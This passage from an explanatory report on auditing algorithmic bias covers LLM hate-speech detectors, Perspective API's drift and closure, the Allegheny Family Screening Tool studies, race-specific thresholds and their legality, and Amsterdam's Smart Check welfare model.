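Wang and Song tested whether the gap for women would narrow if they gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. When they ran the templates again, the gap went from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. DeepSeek still classified a threat to murder "that woman" as violent but not hateful, although it had classified the same threat against each of the other groups as hate speech.

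The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess error for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 statements it had previously caught, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. A platform that pastes its policy into a prompt could therefore reduce protection for any group the policy omits.

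Sending doubtful cases to human moderators would not help much either, because the models were about as confident when they were wrong about women as when they were wrong about other groups.

The four models all come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested them only on short English sentences. Other models may do better or worse. In 2020, BERT also did badly on statements about women, but the commercial services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit handled texts about women best. These results are compatible because the audit used collected texts and Wang and Song used templates. Neither study is enough to conclude that detectors in general protect women well or badly.

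### How a test set can create or hide a gap

On the full HateCheck set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates shared by all seven groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the other gaps in false positive rates also shrank towards zero, but the gap in missed hate against women remained.

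Suppose a detector wrongly flags 70% of harmless posts that contain reclaimed slurs and 2% of other harmless posts, whichever group they are about. If such slurs appear in 15% of the harmless test posts about one group and in none about another, the measured false positive rates are 12.2% and 2%. If the slurs appear in only 1% of the real harmless posts about the first group, the false positive rate for that group in actual use is 2.7%. If the auditor leaves posts with these slurs out of the test, the measured rate is 2% for both groups.

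*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the HateCheck test to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. This is sensible for comparing languages, but a detector would lose no points for flagging every reclaimed slur, even though it would be silencing people who use these words about themselves.

An auditor needs to report results for each kind of sentence as well as for each group, because a single rate per group depends on how many sentences of each kind the test includes. Swapping group names in the same template sentence shows whether a detector reacts to the name. Texts that only some groups write, such as those with reclaimed slurs or in African American English, need their own test, since there may be no equivalent sentence to swap them with.

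Test results also depend on how the test defines hate. All four of Wang and Song's models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not count as protected. For example, HateCheck labels "You are human garbage" as non-hateful because it does not attack a protected group. The models apparently use a broader definition, which would suit a platform that bans all personal abuse.

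### Why one test does not last

Providers can change a model at any time without changing the address to which customers send their texts, so the same text can later get a different score. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 text fragments that Perspective had scored by September 2020 and had it score them again in February 2023. The number it rated as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Only 232 fragments went from non-toxic to toxic.

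Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place without any change to its text. Jigsaw announced some updates but said it could not announce them all. For some of the largest shifts, the researchers found no announcement that explained the change.

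They did not compare groups, so it is unknown whether the retraining narrowed or widened any bias. But a test from 2020 could no longer show how Perspective scored any group's comments in 2023. OpenAI's current moderation tool has the same problem, because customers reach it through a name that always points to the latest model.

Auditors can repeat the tests, but this can be slow or expensive because some services limit the speed of queries and others charge for them. Parts of Hartmann and colleagues' audit took two weeks of continuous requests. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that reduces the number of queries by choosing the texts that will reveal most about the gap between groups, instead of sampling them at random. In two case studies, the method needed substantially fewer queries than three simpler ways of sampling.

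#### Perspective's closure

Nobody will be able to retest Perspective after December 31, 2026. Perspective API's closure notice cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers customers no help moving to another service.

The closure affects research well beyond bias audits. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Eighteen were critiques, and the table shows how the other 223 used it.

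| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a detector to compare with others | 83 |
| To grade language models' outputs or test their safety | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |

In all but the first of these uses, researchers used Perspective's scores as measurements, so its biases could carry over into their results. Some of those biases were large. Perspective scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Researchers comparing toxicity in the two languages could have mistaken this gap for a difference in how people behave.

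Before the closure, the researchers saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive contains the scores and an identifier for each snippet but not the texts, partly to respect the original datasets' licences and access rules. Researchers who can still obtain a dataset will be able to compare a new detector with Perspective or look for further gaps between groups. They will not be able to test new identity swaps, because Perspective would have to score new sentences. Some of the texts may also be unavailable because users and platforms delete posts.

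The survey asks Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. Without them, researchers may never learn what causes Perspective's biases.

### What outside tests leave unknown

Black-box tests measure a gap much better than they explain it. Hiding words shows that "gay" raises a score, but not why the model learned that association. Röttger and colleagues could link BERT's errors to its training data only because they had trained both versions themselves.

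Test sets also differ from the texts a platform receives. The datasets in *Lost in Moderation* are about half hateful. On Civil Comments, 92% of Amazon's flags were correct. With the same error rates, only 11% would be correct on a forum where 1% of texts are hateful. The gap between groups may change too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* proposes that several auditors each test a service with texts from the people they know best, then combine their totals. This should cover more kinds of writing, but it would not reproduce the mix of texts on any particular platform.

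Finally, an outside tester usually has to guess a site's threshold. Perspective had an AUC of 83% on ToxiGen but an accuracy of only 62%, so a site with a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful text, perhaps with a different gap between groups. Some sites delete everything above their threshold, while others have a moderator read it first. Outsiders can test the service a platform uses, but they can't test the decisions its users experience unless the platform publishes its own error rates.

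## What studies of one child-welfare screening tool found

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to score reports of child neglect. The county has shared its records with outside researchers for years, and several teams have used them to check the tool for racial bias. Their results seem to conflict. One team found that staff compensated for racial disparities in the scores, while another found that the scores reduced racial disparities in staff decisions.

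### How the tool works

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of reports. Roughly half of these involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. Staff once relied entirely on their own judgement. They could look up a family's history with the courts, the jail and other county services, but had little guidance on how to use it.

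The county has used the tool since August 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. It uses the same records to estimate each child's chance of removal from home within two years if staff screen in the report. Race is not an input. The estimate becomes a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5% of the children in an older set of test data. A score of 20 therefore means a child ranks in the top 5%, but fewer than half of the children with that score are removed.

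Staff see only the highest score in the family. If that score is 18 or more and one of the children is under 16, they see a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the default is to screen the family in, though a supervisor can override this. There is also a weaker default, a recommendation to screen out families with low scores and no very young children. The investigators who later visit the home never see the score.

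Version 1 ran until November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). That version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and staff saw the higher of the two scores. Version 3 was the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues published their evaluation in July 2026.

### The score with and without staff

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions county staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with those Version 1 would have made alone. They assumed that Version 1 would have screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, the range labeled high risk on the tool's display.

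The score alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who could see the score screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points. The paper's abstract gives the gaps as "20%" and "9%", but a footnote confirms that they are percentage points. In relative terms, the score alone would have screened in Black children 39% more often than white children, and staff did so 17% more often.

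In April 2022, shortly before the researchers were to present the paper at a conference, county employees told them it was based on the wrong dataset. Some of the dataset's identification numbers were faulty, and the county had a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

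| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original data** | | | |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| **Corrected data** | | | |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

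The main finding held after the data were corrected, but two others did not. In the original data, the screen-in rate seemed to rise by about 10 percentage points once staff had the tool, while in the corrected data it hardly changed. The score alone had also looked more accurate than staff, at 51.0% against 46.5%, but the corrected figures were 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

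The corrected comparison also has a weakness, because the two policies differ in how many children they screen in as well as which ones. The score alone would have screened in about 59% of the Black and white children, while staff screened in about 47%. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, avoided this by counting reports instead of children and comparing the policies at the same total number screened in. The score alone would have screened in 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of all others, a gap of 15 points. Staff screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. Staff still narrowed the gap, but by 6 points instead of 11.

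### Why staff overrode the score

Staff often disagreed with the score. In the original data, their decisions differed from the hypothetical score-only policy for more than a third of the children of each race. Supervisors screened out 21% of the children whose scores called for a mandatory screen-in.

Staff overrode the score in both directions, and both kinds of override narrowed the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children. Staff screened out 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children when the score alone would have screened them in. They screened in about 13% of Black children and, judging by the totals, 19.5% of white children when the score alone would have screened them out.

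To find out why, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Most thought the score was too high for families with a long history of public services and too low for families without one. One caseworker pointed out that people with private insurance "go to private therapists", whose records the county does not hold. The county has replied that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score compared with similar families without benefits. In one case the tool gave a family a 20, but the child was already in custody, and the caseworker saw no use in investigating the home. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that another worker dismissed an old prison record because it had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

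Five caseworkers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they paid no attention to race, and a supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, so they can only suggest reasons for the overrides.

A software fault provides some independent evidence that staff used their own judgement. During the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed the wrong score for some families. When the displayed score was too low, staff screened in those families more often than families with similar but correct scores, and the county more often went on to offer them services. Fogliato and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records and that many had learned the job before the tool existed. The fault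 was not random, so the affected families may have differed in other ways. Staff also seemed more ready to screen in 41 reports that wrongly carried the mandatory flag, which hints at over-reliance on the tool, but 41 reports are too few to be sure.

Staff may not keep overriding the score as often as they have. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. If an agency loses its senior staff, its decisions could move closer to those the score alone would produce, including their wider racial gap. An audit of overrides from 2018 is weak evidence of how often staff override the score now.

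### What the design choices changed

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, examined the score itself. Their audit, ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), asked how the tool would have behaved if its developers had made different choices. The county gave the auditors anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, along with the weights of several versions and three months of scores from early 2021. They mostly tested the version in use in July 2021, which they call 2.1. (Rittenhouse and colleagues say that Version 3 arrived in July 2019, so the two teams may number the versions differently.)

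Giving each family one score had the largest measured effect of any choice. When the auditors scored children individually, most scores went to similar shares of Black and non-Black people. In their analysis, the county's rule for high-risk families covered 33% of Black households and 20% of other households.

Using the highest score in a household tends to raise family scores. The auditors give the example of a five-year-old who is the subject of a report and has a score of 5. If a 15-year-old in the same home scores 18, the whole family is high risk. About 15% of children score 18 or more, so if siblings' scores were unrelated, 39% of families with three children would have at least one such score (1 − 0.85³). The real increase is smaller because siblings share much of their history, but a household with more people still has more chances of a high score. Black households also scored higher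 on average than other households of the same size, so size does not fully explain their higher scores.

This choice also affects how well the tool appears to work. Its developers had mostly tested it child by child, though staff use it family by family. When the auditors tested it by family, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and wider racial gaps.

Other choices concerned what the model could count. The auditors retrained it without certain records and compared the results.

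| Records | Who has them | AUC without them (0.739 with) | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% of Black households, 9% of others | 0.737 | Over 10% fewer of the affected families labelled high risk |
| Any past record of jail, juvenile probation or eligibility for benefits | Jail: 65% of Black households, 40% of others | 0.737 | Racial gap in large households fell from 17.4 to 15.6 points |
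| Use of public behavioural health services | Not given by race | Within 0.01 of the original | Removes an input that raised some scores by up to 3 points |

The second row covers what the auditors call "ever-in" features, which mark a person permanently. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail is still marked, however long ago it was and even without a conviction. "Large households" are those with five or more people on the report. Among these, the tool recommended that 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others be screened in.

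Dropping these records would have barely reduced accuracy, which is a strong argument for dropping them. But it would have narrowed the racial gap only slightly. About nine-tenths of the gap in large households remained, probably because the other variables carry much of the same information.

To test for disability bias, the auditors compared records that were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioural health services. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher for those who had. Three points can turn a 15, which leaves the decision to staff, into an 18, which triggers the default. The test shows that the tool counts such a history against a family, but it doesn't measure how many more disabled parents the county investigated as a result.

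The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but received none before publishing. They did not aim to decide whether the tool was fair, and they clearly doubt that agencies should use such tools at all. The retraining results do not depend on that opinion, but they cover only the tool's scores, not what staff did with them.

#### The Justice Department's scrutiny

In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department had been scrutinising the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities (Fortune, 2023). Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, had filed a complaint in October 2022 on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care (WESA, 2023).

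ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* reports that department lawyers contacted Frank before Frank filed a complaint for the Hackney family. Frank also filed or helped with similar claims for two other families, involving mental health conditions and addiction. The department does not appear to have announced any outcome, so the legal question is still open.

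### Staff before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to determine whether adopting the tool made things better or worse, which neither the override studies' imaginary policy nor the ACLU's retrained models can show. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it. They also disclose interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. Katherine Rittenhouse is not named in that disclosure.

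They obtained reports from 2010 to 2020 and analysed those made before October 2019, so that the pandemic would not affect what happened next. This left 79,725 reports on which staff had a choice. They compared how the screening rate changed for reports involving a Black child and for reports involving only white children or white children and those of other races:

change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

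Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the screen-in rate fell by about 4.0 points for Black children and 0.7 for white children, so the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or nearly a third. Differences in allegations, family make-up and risk scores explained some of the original gap. With those held constant, the original gap was 6.4 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.1.

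The largest change was among families with scores of 18 to 20, where the 9.2-point gap shrank by 6 points. This makes sense because the default applies to most of these families. Differences between workers also shrank among the 29 with enough reports to compare. Before the tool, several of them had screened in Black families far more often than white families.

The calculation assumes that, without the tool, the two rates would have changed by the same amount. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no steady earlier trend that would explain the result, although the quarterly figures were noisy. In the yearly figures, the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again, so 3.3 points is an average over a period in which the benefit partly faded, but the improvement among the highest-risk families lasted.

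#### Removals from home

In the analysis of removals, abuse reports served as a control group. The county always investigates them, so the tool could not affect which ones led to an investigation. If some other reform had reduced removals of Black children, the gap should have narrowed for abuse reports too.

They found that the racial gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.9 points among neglect reports after the tool was introduced. Subtracting the change among abuse reports, the control group, gave 1.7 points, about 48% of the earlier gap. This estimate is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 3.5 points. The county had deleted abuse reports from before 2015, leaving little more than a year and a half of data from before the tool. Abuse reports also couldn't serve as a control for the screening result, since staff screen in all of them.

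#### Fewer errors, but not a smaller gap in misses

A narrower gap would not be worth having if staff had achieved it by missing more children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted errors, using removal within six months as a sign that a child had needed help. They call the results false positive and false negative rates, but their figures appear to be shares of all neglect reports rather than of the harmless and harmful ones respectively.

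| Share of all neglect reports | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, but a child removed within six months | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Screened in, but no child removed within six months | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Screened in, but no allegation substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

Every kind of error became less common for both groups. Among abuse reports, both measures of unnecessary investigation rose over the same period, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. For families with the highest scores, investigations that did not lead to removal became more common, a consequence of screening in nearly all of them.

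The miss rate fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The gap between the two rates stayed at 1.5 percentage points, and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 2.0 to 2.3. So the tool seems to have helped both groups without making their protection more equal.

#### Conflicting estimates

Other before-and-after comparisons found a smaller change in the screening gap or none. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of 9 points both before and after the tool was introduced. The corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues were 7.8 points before and 7.1 after. Both studies used about three years of data, and Fogliato and colleagues compared Black children with all other children, not just white children.

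If half the reports in Fogliato and colleagues' data involved a Black child, their estimate of no change has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues' estimate of 3.3 points has a margin of about 1.4, so the two ranges overlap. Stanford researchers also evaluated Version 1 for the county (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). According to Cheng and colleagues, the Stanford researchers found that the tool narrowed the gap in screening but may have widened the gap in accuracy. None of these studies found that the tool widened the screening gap, but the claim that it narrowed the gap is less well established.

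### Why the findings can all be true

The studies measured gaps against different alternatives.

| Study | First policy | Second policy | Racial gap, first and second (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | Score alone | Staff with the score | 17.9 and 7.1 |
| ACLU | Tool as built | Tool without permanent marks | 17.4 and 15.6 (large households) |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Staff without the tool | Staff with the tool | 10.9 and 7.6 |

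A score with a wide racial gap can still narrow the gap in human decisions. Suppose a county gets 1,000 reports about Black families and 1,000 about white families, and 400 of the Black families and 250 of the white families have high scores. Before the tool, staff screen in 70% of the high-scoring Black families and 60% of the high-scoring white families, along with 45% of the remaining Black families and 36% of the remaining white families. With the tool, the default raises the rate for high-scoring families to 80% for both races. Staff have no time for extra investigations, so they screen in fewer of the remaining families, 35% of the Black families and 32% of the white families.

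| Policy | Black families screened in | White families screened in | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only, without staff | 400 | 250 | 15 |
| Staff before the tool | 550 | 420 | 13 |
| Staff with the tool | 530 | 440 | 9 |

The score has the widest gap of the three, yet introducing it reduces the staff's gap from 13 points to 9. Staff had been treating families with the same score differently depending on race, and the default limits this. They still use their own judgement for families the default doesn't cover, which keeps the final gap below the score's. Real staff changed their decisions similarly. Fogliato and colleagues found that the screening rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that met the mandatory threshold and fell from 61% to 49% for others.

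An auditor should therefore choose the comparison that matches the decision the agency faces. A county that wants to save money by cutting hotline staff needs the first comparison in the table of studies. A county rebuilding its model needs the second, and one deciding whether to adopt a model at all needs the third. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the first comparison purely theoretical because the county they studied never meant the tool to work unsupervised, but critics have feared that an agency might one day use it that way.

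Even the third may not apply elsewhere. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) argues that researchers should compare such tools with the other screening methods in use, and notes that about two-thirds of states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a manual checklist. Allegheny's staff had no such score before 2016, so the tool might add less where staff already use a checklist. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment at another agency, found that showing workers a score narrowed racial gaps in investigations among low-risk children, whereas Allegheny's largest change was among the highest-risk families. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that only 4% of the children in that other agency's caseload were Black.

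### Removal as the measure of error

Nearly all these studies judge the tool partly by whether the county later removed a child. Removal is serious and requires a court order, so it is better evidence of danger than another call about the family. But it is also a decision by the system under study. If caseworkers persuade a court to remove a child who was safe, the measure counts the investigation as correct. It counts a case as a false positive when an investigator finds a family in trouble and arranges help that keeps the children at home.

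Misses are just as hard to count, because a screened-out child is usually removed from home only after someone reports the family again. The doubled rate of misses for Black children in Rittenhouse and colleagues' table could therefore reflect worse protection, closer scrutiny or both.

Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that caseworkers and courts sometimes remove children wrongly. They argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, since investigators never see the score, so changes over time are still informative. This reasonably defends the before-and-after result, but it does not justify comparing error levels between Black and white families, because mistaken removals could have been more common for one group throughout.

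The tool also learns from past removals, which its own scores now influence. In its audit, the ACLU calls this a feedback loop and does not treat removals as ground truth. The workers Cheng and colleagues interviewed were mainly trying to judge whether a child was safe now, not whether a court would remove the child within two years, so scoring their decisions against removals penalises them for answering a different question.

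Hospital records are a more independent measure of harm than a child welfare agency's own decisions, because the agency does not decide which children get hurt. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced the number of children taken to hospital with injuries. The Allegheny studies described here include no comparable result, so the claim that the tool made children safer rests mostly on the county's own later decisions.

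## Correcting a biased detector and testing it again

A gap in error rates can come from the training data, the labels, the inputs, the threshold or the staff, and a fix for one may not help with another.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data contains almost nothing from one group | Collect or rebalance data | Gathering and labelling cases | Gives wrong labels more weight |
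| Annotators misread one group | Relabel | Paying people with the right knowledge | New annotators misread it too |
| Labels record an agency's decisions, not harm | Predict a different outcome | Fewer examples, if the outcome is rarer | New outcome has its own bias |
| Inputs reveal group membership | Remove proxies | Some accuracy | Other inputs carry the same information |
| Threshold produces too many of one error | Move it | More of the other error | Breaks the law, if it differs by group |
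| Staff respond badly to flags | Change what a flag leads to | Staff time and training | Staff return to old habits |
| Tool is no better than what it replaced | Withdraw it | Loss of its correct flags | Old process is just as biased |

To help developers choose a remedy, Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", which measures underrepresentation, label bias and proxies in a dataset. They call it a proof of concept. In their case study, it helped predict which datasets would produce discriminatory models and whether a remedy would work.

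### Better data, labels and inputs

Group-balanced sampling takes little extra work, but it only reuses cases the developer already has. Collecting new data can reduce people's privacy. Allegheny County has considered adding private insurance data to its screening tool to include more information about middle-class and wealthier families, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). That might make the score less skewed, but it would give the county health information about families who had never asked it for help.

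Relabelling works well for text because annotators can reread the original. One easy way to do it is to tell them the likely dialect. Child-welfare records are much harder to relabel because nobody can go back and see a home as it was five years ago, and a second reader has only what the first investigator wrote down.

An agency can instead change what the model predicts. Allegheny County stopped predicting new reports and predicted only removals of children from their homes, which are better evidence of danger but still depend partly on the county's own decisions. An agency can also add a missing input, as VA did when it added military sexual trauma to REACH VET.

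Agencies seem to find removing proxies the most natural remedy. But Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) concluded in 2019 that there was "no realistic way" to remove demographic information from its records, and it adjusted its thresholds instead.

### Changing what a flag leads to

Los Angeles County scores investigations after its hotline has screened them in. Since 2021, investigations that score in the top 10% and involve a child aged 10 or younger have received closer supervision. According to Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022), one aim of the pilot was to find reporting patterns that led to unnecessary investigations of Black families.

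In July 2025 the county began using low scores too. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software picks out investigations in the lower half of the risk range that also meet other conditions, such as no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff then decide whether to close the case without a full investigation, sometimes with a referral to a community service. In five months at three offices, 378 of 2,005 investigations met the conditions.

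This use spares families scrutiny, but a score that is too low can now lead staff to close the case of a child who needs help. All three offices said that the software sometimes picked neglect cases whose hotline notes clearly called for an investigation, typically because the family had little history with the agency. The main safeguard is that staff read the notes before deciding. An earlier county review also found low scores on reports that seemed to warrant investigation. It covered 40 low-scoring reports about Black children that had ended without a finding, and the reviewers still thought the hotline had been right to screen them in, often because of domestic violence.

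### What moving a threshold costs

Oregon's tool estimated the chance that the state would remove a child from home within two years and converted it into a score from 1 to 4. This report counts a 3 or 4 as a flag. The department set separate thresholds for each racial group to bring the groups' error rates closer together. The department's tables identify the groups only by codes, which apparently have the meanings given here.

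| Group | False positive rate, before and after | False negative rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% → 21% | 36% → 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% → 21% | 29% → 27% |
| Native American | 34% → 27% | 24% → 30% |
| White or Asian | 16% → 20% | 34% → 30% |
| All | 17% → 21% | 33% → 29% |

The new thresholds made it harder for Native American children to get a high score. Take 1,000 of them and suppose that the state removes 7%, the average for all groups. False alarms among the other 930 fall from 316 to 251, and misses among the 70 rise from about 17 to 21. That is 0.06 more missed cases for each false alarm avoided, or one for every 15 or so. In general, with base rate *b*,

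extra misses per false alarm avoided = *b* × rise in false negative rate / [(1 − *b*) × fall in false positive rate]

The number of extra misses per false alarm avoided depends heavily on the base rate. If the state removed 15% of these children, there would be one extra miss for every six or seven false alarms avoided.

For Black children the thresholds moved the other way. At the same 7% base rate, the change catches about five more removals per 1,000 children and adds 56 false alarms. Oregon's fairness correction flagged more Black families because the original tool had missed a larger share of the Black children whom the state later removed. The correction is only as fair as those removals, because if caseworkers had removed some Black children without good reason, part of the correction consisted of flagging more families like theirs.

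Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 81% to 79%. But the share of all children who received high scores rose from 21% to 24%, so some of the new balance came from flagging more of them.

### The legal objection to separate thresholds

With separate thresholds, two children with the same estimated risk can get different scores because of their race. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that US courts are likely to see such methods as affirmative action. It compares separate thresholds to a university's policy of adding points to minority applicants' scores, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). On this view of equal protection, a government needs an exceptional justification beyond good intentions to classify people by race.

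European law raises a similar problem. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) compares separate thresholds to quotas. The EU's Court of Justice has held that merit must come first and that preference for a disadvantaged group may only break a tie, so the paper argues that methods that require treating groups differently are unlikely to survive a legal challenge. According to Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, Dutch equal-treatment law bars using protected traits as an explicit factor in the decisions it covers, apart from narrow exceptions such as proportionate measures to reduce an existing disadvantage.

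*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) makes a good argument that EU law must allow an organisation to adjust biased scores, because the law would otherwise force it to discriminate. The paper makes this claim more tentatively where the groups really do differ in base rate. An agency relying on the argument therefore needs evidence that its labels are wrong, which it usually lacks. The leading cases also concern jobs and university places, so it is unclear how courts would treat a flag that sends an investigator to someone's home.

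### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used nationality to correct a model's training but not to score anyone. The model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation, a job that caseworkers had done. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

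The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city dropped age after objections from its Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, but the council still wanted the whole project stopped.

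#### The bias found before launch

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

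The size of the bias depended on how it was measured. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

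The city chose the second measure, by which non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By false positive rate, they were 70% more likely. The city's measure divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigation. The figures imply that those people made up about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants, so the measure understated the risk to non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse than non-Dutch applicants.

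#### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link in the training data between nationality and needing investigation, so inputs that hinted at nationality became less useful for predicting who needed investigation.

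On the earlier applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap in the reliability of flags widened, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that the model might still be unfair to people with particular combinations of traits, such as women with a migration background.

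The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, dates this pilot to April–July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June–August. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better than they were at picking the right ones.

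The model produced extra flags because more than half of its training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. As a result, it predicted far too many problems, and its threshold was too low. Raising the threshold would probably have reduced the extra flags.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance could also have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The city could not release individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself. It could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

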